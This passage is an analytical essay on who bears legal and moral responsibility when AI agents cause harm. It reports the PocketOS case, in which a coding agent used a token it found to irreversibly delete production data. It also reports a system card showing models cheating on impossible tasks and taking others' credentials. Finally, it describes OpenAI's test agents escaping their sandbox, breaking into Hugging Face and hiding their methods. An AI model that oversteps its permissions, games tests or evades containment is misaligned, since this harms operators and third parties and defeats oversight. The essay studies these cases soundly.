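Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. Within days, Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, which suggests that it could have done so earlier. It also improved its rollback system and developed a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Replit had built the agent and ran the database, so it controlled nearly all the technical safeguards, while Lemkin could do little more than give the agent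 instructions.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Responsibility is harder to divide in the second case, because four companies were involved. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of its system used for testing. The agent was Cursor, a coding product made by Anysphere, and it was running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

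1. The agent found that a login credential did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
2. It searched for a way to do so and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. A token is a string of characters that a program uses like a password. PocketOS had created this one to add and remove web addresses.
3. It used the token to send one deletion command to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control Railway's services.
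4. Railway's system deleted the volume, which contained the production database and its backups.

The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, so when people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, its customers had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered everything from a separate set of disaster backups, so PocketOS's lasting loss was the disruption and the cost of the repair work. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that the recovery took about 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane. But Crane had alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

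### What the rules and the token allowed

The agent had written rules from both Cursor and PocketOS. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a command in git, a program that tracks versions of code, so the agent broke the rule's purpose but not its wording. It also quoted, in capitals and with an expletive, a rule never to guess, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

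An agent that tracked the reasons behind these rules, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require, would have inferred that destroying a database is worse than overwriting some code. But a host cannot rely on every agent to do this, and Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". He wanted the systems that carry out commands to enforce the limits.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access and that nothing had warned him of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He conceded that the process for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Other customers seem to have been confused too. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's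 forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user thought customers would be fine if they did not leave a key in "a random file like this guy did", but added that keys with limited access would be nice to have.

Nobody at PocketOS had authorised the agent to use this token. Information Age reports that when critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." This is a fair point about authority, but it does not settle whether PocketOS took reasonable care. Any credential an agent can read is in practice part of its permissions, whether or not the operator intended that.

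### Who could have prevented the deletion

One way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, trace this test to the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. They use it to explain why AI providers might be liable, since users often cannot detect a defect in an agent or change how it works. The test gives a more mixed result at PocketOS.

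| Party | What it could have done | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Railway, the cloud host | Delayed deletions made through its API, and shown clearly what each token could do | Low |
| PocketOS, the operator | Kept the token where the agent could not read it, and kept a recent backup elsewhere | Low for the token, moderate for the backup |
| Anysphere, the agent maker | Required approval before the agent deleted data or used a password it had found | Moderate, because of extra interruptions |
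| Anthropic, the model developer | Trained the model more reliably to ask before doing either | High, with no guarantee of success |

Of the parties involved, Railway could most easily have taken an effective precaution. It already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions ordered through its dashboard, but it carried out those ordered through its API immediately. Railway had also built a workflow for delayed deletions, which Abdelwahab has described, so most of the engineering was done. Within days of the incident, Railway extended the delay to the API. A delay would also have protected customers against human mistakes, and it would have worked with any model or coding product.

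Railway can answer that it did what an authenticated customer told it to do, and that other customers' automated scripts relied on immediate deletion. Cooper described the event as a "rogue customer AI" using a token with full permissions, although he also acknowledged that the old API route lacked the delay. But Railway knew that agents were using its platform. According to Crane, it had promoted a connection built for AI agents the day before the deletion. (The agent at PocketOS did not use that connection, which Abdelwahab says offers only a fixed set of tools.)

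PocketOS could also have taken simple precautions. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do, which reduces his fault on that point. The lack of a recent backup with another company is harder to excuse, because PocketOS's customers cannot operate without its data. Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Crane called the warning "buried", but a copy elsewhere would also have protected PocketOS against a fire, a burglary or a dispute with Railway.

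Anysphere's share of the responsibility depends on facts that are not public. Crane quotes its documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. He also describes an incident in December 2025 in which a Cursor agent kept running commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and an Anysphere employee acknowledged "a critical bug". If PocketOS had left approvals on and Cursor ran the deletion without asking, Anysphere would be seriously at fault. If PocketOS had turned approvals off to save time, much of that fault would move to PocketOS. Crane does not mention in his post which settings PocketOS used.

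Anthropic knew something about the risk. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and faults, it reported that the model had sometimes been irresponsible in acquiring access tokens during internal use. In one case, the model could not log in to GitHub, so it found and used another user's token instead of asking. In another, it destroyed changes a user had made to some code. These incidents closely resemble the agent's first steps at PocketOS.

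The same report also contains evidence in Anthropic's favour: Claude Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than its predecessor across more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which involved wiping data volumes. Anthropic found that better instructions could reduce some of the excess initiative in coding, and changed Claude Code accordingly. PocketOS was using Cursor, so those changes would not have helped it unless Anysphere had made similar ones.

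In another test, Anthropic gave the model coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and the model cheated in 50 percent of them. When Anthropic instructed it to report such problems rather than cheat, the rate fell to 23 percent. A written rule can therefore make bad behaviour much rarer, but a company that relies on one should expect the agent to break it occasionally.

On this evidence, Railway probably deserves the largest share of responsibility and PocketOS the next largest. Anysphere's share could be larger than either if its approval system failed. Anthropic's seems smaller, because retraining a model is a costly and unreliable way to prevent harm that a two-day delay prevents almost completely. But Anthropic had published a warning, and a court might ask whether it had done enough to get that warning to the companies building products on its model. *Victim of AI agent that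 deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that neither Anysphere nor Anthropic had commented publicly by the time Railway announced its changes.

### Was Crane a moral crumple zone?

Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reports that many internet users blamed Crane and sided with the companies. The reaction was similar in September 2026, after a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Reddit users called the incident "a classic case of FAFO", slang for suffering the consequences of one's own recklessness.

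The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a human operator is wrongly blamed for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. The blame placed on the operator protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Public discussion focused on their mistakes, but years of reliance on automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

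Crane's position was similar in some ways. He did not choose the deletion, nobody could have intervened within nine seconds, and he had not understood what the token allowed. Blaming only him distracts from Railway's lack of a deletion delay, which also put its other customers at risk.

But he had much more control beforehand than Elish's pilots did. He ran the company, so he could decide which products it used, where it kept its passwords and how it backed up its data. Those decisions were not made in an emergency, and he can be held responsible for them. He also did not take all the blame, because more than 6.8 million people viewed his post and Railway changed its product within days.

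The idea would fit an employee better. Suppose PocketOS had told a junior programmer to use Cursor on a computer where someone else had left the token, then fired the programmer after the deletion. The programmer would have been closest to the agent but would have had no say over the token, the backups or the choice of host.

### Dividing a loss of 100,000 dollars

In most American states, courts reduce a claimant's damages by the claimant's own share of the fault. **All the figures in this example are invented.** Suppose that PocketOS lost $100,000 and sued the other three companies, and that a jury divided the fault as follows:

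- Railway: 40 percent
- PocketOS: 30 percent
- Anysphere: 20 percent
- Anthropic: 10 percent

PocketOS would bear $30,000 of the loss and recover $40,000 from Railway, $20,000 from Anysphere and $10,000 from Anthropic. The agent, which is not a legal person, has no share. Researchers have also asked mock jurors to divide fault in cases involving AI.

In some states, a small increase in PocketOS's share near 50 percent could eliminate its damages. California reduces damages in proportion to the claimant's share, however large it is. Georgia allows no damages to a claimant whose share is 50 percent or more, and Texas allows none to a claimant whose share is more than 50 percent.

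| PocketOS's share of the fault | California | Georgia | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| 49% | $51,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 51% | $49,000 | $0 | $0 |

Raising PocketOS's share of the fault from 50 to 51 percent would cost it $50,000 in Texas but $1,000 in California. The three defendants would therefore have a strong reason to argue together that Crane was mostly to blame, even if they disagreed about everything else. Maryland and a few other states generally refuse damages to a claimant who was at fault at all.

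The division also matters if a defendant cannot pay. If Anysphere were insolvent and each company owed only its own share, PocketOS would lose $20,000 of its award. Under joint and several liability, PocketOS could collect the full $70,000 from Railway, which would then have to pursue the others for their shares.

### Contracts and purely financial loss

PocketOS's claim might never reach a jury, because software companies' standard terms commonly exclude liability for lost data and lost profits, and limit any remaining liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose, again with invented figures, that PocketOS had agreed to such a limit and had paid Railway $3,000 that year. It could then recover at most $3,000 from Railway instead of $40,000, and the jury's percentages would hardly matter. The refund Replit offered Lemkin is close to what he could have expected under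 similar terms.

Many courts will not enforce such a limit when the company was grossly negligent, which means its failure was much more serious than ordinary carelessness. PocketOS might argue that immediate, irreversible deletion was grossly negligent, but Railway could reply that many programs carry out a valid command without requiring confirmation.

A company without a contract with the defendant faces another obstacle. American courts generally do not allow negligence claims for financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the people who had chartered the ship lost the use of it during the repairs. The Supreme Court held that they could not recover their losses from the dock. Without some such limit, one careless act could make a company liable to everyone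 who did business with its victim.

The rule might defeat a claim by PocketOS against Anthropic if PocketOS obtained Claude only through Cursor. PocketOS would argue that the deleted data was its property. American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether losing data counts as property damage. The car rental firms would have an even weaker claim against Railway or Anthropic, because they resemble the people who chartered the ship. They would have to rely on their contracts with PocketOS, which may also limit what they can recover.

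Gabison and Xian see a case for letting contracts divide the risk, since an AI provider may be unwilling to accept a liability it cannot estimate. Drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, they argue that the parties can best allocate such risks themselves once legislators and courts have made clear who is initially liable. This works well when both sides can negotiate, but a small business that accepts a cloud host's standard terms has not negotiated anything. The loss may then fall on the weaker party even if the stronger one could have prevented it more cheaply.

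### The Reasonable Agent standard

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts use an agent's log to find the point at which it departed from its task. For each harmful step, a court would ask four questions:

1. Does the log contain a goal set by a person?
2. Do the agent's recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step in an ordinary way?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had been given?
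4. Did the agent do something high-risk without confirmation, such as an irreversible act or one that affected other people?

Yao's examples include Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He told the organisers he could not pay that, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship served his goal, but he had never approved it.

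In such cases, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. The client decides what the contractor should achieve but not how, and is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. Liability would then move to the company that gave the agent dangerous abilities without suitable limits. If nothing in the log connects the act to the user's goal, Yao compares the agent to an employee on a "frolic", who has abandoned the employer's work. The user would not be liable, and the developer would face strict liability for a defective design.

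The PocketOS case falls into the contractor category, because the agent deleted the volume to fix a problem that was blocking its task. The third question is harder to answer, because Railway's system permitted the deletion but PocketOS had created the token for something else. The Replit case would depend largely on what the log showed. The deletion might count as a frolic, because it happened during a code freeze, when Lemkin had not authorised any change that it could have served.

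Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would then define what a careful developer has to build into an agent:

- confirmation before high-risk acts
- clear information about sources and uncertainty when people rely on the agent's advice
- regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal
- records that nobody can secretly alter

Courts could check whether these features existed without judging how an AI model works internally. Confirmation would have mattered most at PocketOS. Yao notes that some coding agents already ask before running commands, but says the legal question is whether they also ask before acts such as irreversible changes to a production system. A user who knowingly switches to an autonomous mode may take on more of the fault, but this would not excuse the developer for everything the agent then does.

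The proposal has weaknesses, some of which Yao acknowledges. Confirmation can become a formality, like any other approval step. The company that keeps the log may also be the defendant, so Yao would let courts count missing records against it. The contractor comparison mainly explains when a user should pay for harm to someone else, but PocketOS was seeking compensation for its own loss.

The log would also show little about Railway's role. It could show that the agent sent a deletion command and that Railway's system carried it out, but not that the page for creating tokens was unclear or that the dashboard had a delay the API lacked. A court that looked only at whether the agent departed from its task could easily miss the simplest way to have prevented the loss.

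### The responsibility tensor

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to calculate each party's responsibility from records of how the system was built and what it did. They begin with a party's causal contribution, which is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if that party's decisions had been removed or made neutral:

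*causal contribution = probability of harm as things were − probability of harm without this party's decisions*

They then multiply the result by 1 if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm and by 0 if it could not. Each party's responsibility is proportional to the product. Any responsibility the individual parties do not bear goes to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not.

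The following figures for PocketOS are also invented. They are based on the assumptions that the deletion was certain as things stood, that every party could have foreseen it, and that institutions bear no responsibility.

| Party | Chance of the loss without its decisions | Causal contribution | Share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | 5% | 0.95 | 32% |
| PocketOS | 10% | 0.90 | 31% |
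| Anysphere | 40% | 0.60 | 20% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 0.50 | 17% |

The "tensor" is a three-dimensional table of parties, harms and eight aspects of responsibility, including law, morality and professional standards. Each party has a score between 0 and 1 for each combination of harm and aspect. A party's overall score is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by a weight that reflects the importance of the aspect. For example, if Railway scored 0.5 on law, with a weight of 0.6, and 0.3 on professional standards, with a weight of 0.4, its overall score would be 0.3 plus 0.12, or 0.42. Hu and colleagues want the parties to agree on the weights before they start using an agent. People with different values would still disagree about the weights, but they would do so openly.

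The formula is less precise than it looks because it treats foreseeability as all or nothing, whereas a jury could find that PocketOS should have been somewhat more careful. If a court decided that PocketOS could not have foreseen that a token for web addresses could delete a database, PocketOS's share in the table would fall from 31 percent to zero, and Railway's would rise to 46 percent. The formula also doesn't determine how much responsibility institutions bear, because it defines their share as whatever is left over without fixing the other parties' total.

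A party's causal contribution can also differ from its fault. If the loss could not have happened without any one of the four companies' decisions, all four would have the same causal contribution and bear 25 percent of the responsibility each, although Railway could have prevented the loss far more easily than Anthropic. When two failures would each have caused the harm alone, removing either one would change nothing, so both parties would have a causal contribution of zero and institutions would bear all the responsibility.

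Hu and colleagues tested only part of the proposal. They trained monitors to recognise, from the first steps of an agent's work, when it was likely to fail, and the monitors did much better than chance on four sets of tasks. In one set, where agents had to complete tasks on websites, a typical warning sign was that the agent left the site to search Google, on average 40 percent of the way through. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the platform operator, for not restricting where the agent could go, but they don't calculate each party's share of responsibility. Such a monitor could give a company time to stop an agent, but it doesn't estimate what would have happened if a particular company had acted differently, which the formula requires.

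## Amazon v. Perplexity: an agent with its user's permission but not the website's

Railway deleted PocketOS's data because the agent's command came with a valid token. Amazon, by contrast, wants to keep out an agent even when its user has logged in with a valid password. In November 2025, it sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser, Comet, can shop on Amazon for its user. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the agent browsed and bought products "at users' direction".

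The case is therefore about whose permission an agent needs. Amazon had trouble keeping Comet off its website, but Comet's users could direct and stop it, so nobody had lost control of it even under the UN panel's loose definition.

### How Comet shops

Perplexity made Comet widely available on 2 October 2025. The browser includes an optional agent called the Assistant. The most detailed public description comes from McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, which they filed in support of Perplexity for a digital rights group, the browser maker Mozilla and three other organisations. Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find a cheap kettle:

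1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it, with the user's request, to Perplexity's servers.
3. AI systems on those servers choose the next step, such as opening a product page, and send an instruction back.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

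The user's password stays on the user's computer. Amazon recognises a returning customer by a cookie, a string of characters that its server stored in the browser, and Comet sends the cookie back just as Chrome would. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Amazon's own expert acknowledged there were "no direct requests" from Perplexity. But Perplexity does receive pictures of the pages the Assistant works on, which can show private information such as past orders.

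### Amazon's objections and Perplexity's reply

Amazon reportedly first asked Perplexity in late 2024 to stop using agents to buy things on its site, and Perplexity agreed. By August 2025, Perplexity was doing it again through Comet. Transport Topics' *Amazon Demands Perplexity Stop AI Tool's Purchasing Ability* reports Amazon's claim that the agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome user and that, after Amazon blocked it, Perplexity released a new version that got around the block.

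Browsers normally identify themselves with a "user-agent string", a short text that they send with each request. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Amazon's terms of use prohibited robots and similar data-gathering tools. On 31 October 2025, in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop and accused it of having "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued four days later.

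Perplexity argued that the Assistant's actions were in effect the user's own. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. Perplexity said that if anyone intended to enter the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, it was the user. Amazon argued that a third party was entering without permission. It said that a traditional browser passively displays pages, whereas Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions, and that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

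Each side described part of the system accurately. The user sets the goal, but Perplexity's servers determine most of the clicks, whereas Safari does not when it fills in an address.

### Authorisation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Amazon sued mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which dates from 1986. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out what a company has to prove in a civil claim:

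1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It did so without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had.
3. It obtained information from a protected computer.
4. This caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Comet's users plainly intended to shop on Amazon. The dispute was about access and authorisation. The Act does not define "without authorization", and courts have worked out its meaning case by case. Intention is a harder question for OpenAI's test agents than for Comet's users, because no one directed the steps the agents took to break into Hugging Face.

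| Case | What the defendant did | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) | Used members' private data with their consent to send promotional messages, after Facebook had told it to stop | Liable |
| *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) | A police officer searched a database he was allowed to use, for an improper purpose | No violation |
| *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) | Collected public profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop | Public pages need no authorisation |
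| *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) | Offered a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers | No access for the passive collection |

In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or part of it, and breaking a rule about how to use it is not hacking. A password requirement is a gate, so a web page open to the public has none. McSherry and colleagues argued that most of Amazon's pages are public, so Comet's users needed no authorisation to view them. That argument is weaker for basket and checkout pages, which belong to a particular account.

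The customer was authorized to access those pages. The difficult question was whether that authorization extended to the maker of an agent the customer had chosen. *Power Ventures* suggested that it did not, at least once the website had refused permission.

### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a lawsuit continues. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding of strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, an agent that enters a private account needs permission from both the customer and the website. Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* but considered the question close.

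The injunction never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to begin. According to the timeline in Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the judges at the 11 June hearing doubted that instructing Comet was like using the search function of an ordinary browser, but one of them also worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction.

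On 4 August 2026, the three judges unanimously cancelled the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the main passages of Judge Milan Smith's opinion. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which Smith took to mean a person. He wrote that the Assistant, "however advanced", is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Act does count a company such as Perplexity as a person, but Smith held that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. He held that the user had accessed them, with the Assistant's help.

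Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA has criminal as well as civil penalties, and he was concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make criminals of people who used an AI browser.

The appeals court decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not have to decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation. Chesney's ruling that Perplexity needed it can no longer support an injunction, but the appeals court did not rule that a customer's permission is enough.

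### Problems with the ruling

Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle who used it. A person who steers a remote-controlled machine into a warehouse has arguably entered the warehouse, and Perplexity's servers steered the Assistant. The ruling depends more on the source of the requests to Amazon, which all came from the user's computer. The result might be different if the same agent ran in a browser on Perplexity's servers, even if the user gave the same instruction and Amazon received the same order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) already advises agent makers to avoid direct connections between their computers and the websites their agents visit.

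The distinction makes sense for a law against breaking into computers, but it is a poor general guide to responsibility. In the *Workday* case, Judge Lin asked whether the software took part in the employer's decisions. A court that asked a similar question here would give more weight to the clicks that Perplexity's servers selected.

Amazon made a second claim under California's computer crime law, and Smith's reasoning is less convincing there too. That law defines access to include instructing a computer or causing input to it, and Perplexity's instructions did lead to input on Amazon's site. Smith replied that the law still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

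On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, warning that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when a company like Perplexity is responsible for its agent's actions (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court, and no court has made a final decision on Amazon's claims.

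The association's worry has some basis, but Smith tried to limit the effect of his ruling. He wrote that it did not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including under tort law, which covers negligence. If Comet bought the wrong item or leaked a customer's data, the ruling would not protect Perplexity from a negligence claim.

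A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. This could give Amazon considerable power. Ropes & Gray points out that although hiQ had defeated LinkedIn's argument under the CFAA, a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban.

But Amazon's customers agree to its terms when they open an account, so if it is the user who enters the site, the user may also be breaking its rules. In comments on McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users if Perplexity is not liable. Amazon has little reason to sue people for shopping with it, though it could close their accounts. It might also argue that Perplexity induced customers to break their contracts or interfered with Amazon's property.

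### Competition and the right to refuse

Amazon's own shopping agent, Rufus, does not compare prices on other websites. An agent like Comet can, and it can also ignore advertisements. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes Perplexity's complaint that Amazon cared more about "serving you ads, sponsored results" and upsells than about helping customers. A right to refuse agents would therefore let Amazon exclude a competitor while citing security.

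McSherry and colleagues list companies that have used the CFAA against price comparison services, including the airlines Southwest and Ryanair. They cite an estimate that obstacles to comparing air fares cost American consumers $7.3 billion a year. Smith accepted part of this objection, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

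Amazon answers that apps offering to shop elsewhere on a customer's behalf should "operate openly" and accept a seller's decision not to take part. Its examples are food delivery apps and restaurants, and online travel agencies and airlines. It also says Comet provides a "significantly degraded" shopping experience. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon added that website owners must be able to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents".

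The comparison with delivery apps only partly fits, because a delivery app presents a restaurant's menu to the public as part of its own business, while Comet works in the account of someone who is already Amazon's customer. Amazon has a better case for requiring agents to identify themselves, since it cannot properly investigate fraud or limit server load if it mistakes agents for people. But an agent that identifies itself is also easy to block for commercial reasons, so Perplexity had a reason to hide the Assistant even if it was harmless.

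### What platforms and agents could owe each other

A platform can already require agents to identify themselves, detect and block those that don't, and limit how many requests a visitor may make in a given time. Ropes & Gray recommends such measures together with clearer terms. The August ruling only makes the CFAA much harder to use against a company whose agent works through the user's browser, and does not require Amazon to admit any agent.

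In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose giving platforms duties in return. A "delegation right" would let account holders authorise an agent to do things in their account that they may already do by hand, and withdraw that authorisation at any time. The right would not make the agent a new customer, extend what the account allows or let the agent bypass security.

They compare three arrangements. If the platform decides which agents to admit, it can keep out dangerous ones, but it can also wait until an agent maker has invested in working with its site and then threaten to block the agent. In an invented example, adapting an agent to Amazon would cost a company $6 million, and the agent would create $10 million of value. If Amazon could demand half of that value for access, the company would receive $5 million and lose $1 million, so it would not build the agent, even though the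 agent would have produced a net gain of $4 million. Economists call this problem "hold-up".

If users decide, the threat disappears, but agent makers then have too little reason to prevent harm to the platform or to other people. Zhang and Xu prefer a third arrangement, in which only agents certified to meet a safety standard have protected access. In their simulation of a market like Amazon's, agent makers invest 47 percent of the ideal amount when the platform decides and 94 percent under certification. Zhang and Xu chose the values behind these figures, so the figures illustrate the argument but do not measure any real market. Almost all of the simulated benefit comes from the extra investment rather than from greater safety.

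To qualify, an agent would have to:

- act only within the user's authorisation, and disclose that it is automated where this matters
- keep to rate limits and slow down when a site is overloaded
- collect only the data it needs for the task
- keep reliable logs and have a procedure for security incidents

The platform could not then refuse the agent merely because it was automated. It could suspend an agent that broke the rules, but it would have to record its reasons and allow an appeal, and emergency suspensions would be temporary. If Amazon's account is correct, Comet would not meet the conditions because it posed as Chrome. If Perplexity identified Comet and met the other conditions, Amazon would have to admit it even though it competes with Rufus.

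Much would depend on who issues the certificates. Platforms know their own systems best but could use the standard to exclude competitors. A government agency might not keep up with the technology. Zhang and Xu see advantages in independent auditors under public supervision, particularly where the platform competes with the agent maker.

They also suggest that when something goes wrong, responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent or control the risk. Their "agent provider" is the agent maker, and their "account holder" is usually the operator.

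| Party | Main responsibilities in Zhang and Xu's proposal |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Acts beyond the user's authorisation, unsafe automation, privacy breaches by the agent, missing logs, and ignoring rate limits or a user's withdrawal of permission |
| Platform | Arbitrary exclusion of certified agents, favouring its own products in the name of security, refusals without recorded reasons, and careless security |
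| Account holder | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, using a sound agent unlawfully, and knowingly overriding required warnings |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, and failure to update standards once a risk is known |

The Australian gym case fits this division well. The agent's maker would be responsible for the cancellation that nobody had authorised, and the company running the booking system would be responsible for failing to check who was cancelling. Andrew would probably owe nothing, because he had not knowingly done anything wrong.

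The proposal handles careless operators less well, because every item on the account holder's list involves intention or knowledge. MJ Rathbun's operator told an agent to stop asking for guidance and did not read what it published. Nothing on the list would cover that conduct unless the operator had overridden a required warning, even though the operator could have prevented the harm more easily than anyone else.

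## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack, but nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack a real company. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were when they broke in. Amazon, by contrast, knew whose agent was on its website, and a customer had asked that agent to shop there.

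OpenAI was the model developer, the agent maker and the operator, so responsibility is easier to assign than in the PocketOS case, which involved four companies. People disagree about whether the agents did what OpenAI told them to do, and about which laws apply when software does something that would be a crime if an employee did it.

### The task and what the agents did instead

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known vulnerability and has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says it wanted to measure whether a model could exploit the given vulnerability, not whether it could get the answer some other way.

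The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The research model, which had been trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, did most of the damage. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks, because they would have hidden the models' full abilities. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept the agents off the internet.

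Some of the tasks were impossible, because the vulnerability did not actually allow an exploit. This was a mistake by the people who made the test. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent, and agents working on these tasks were the most likely to look for another way to pass. They did several things that nobody had asked for:

- They set up a message board and pooled their work.
- They got out of the sandbox and onto the internet.
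- They broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code.
- They used accounts or systems belonging to customers of two other companies.
- They tried to hide how they had obtained their results.

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

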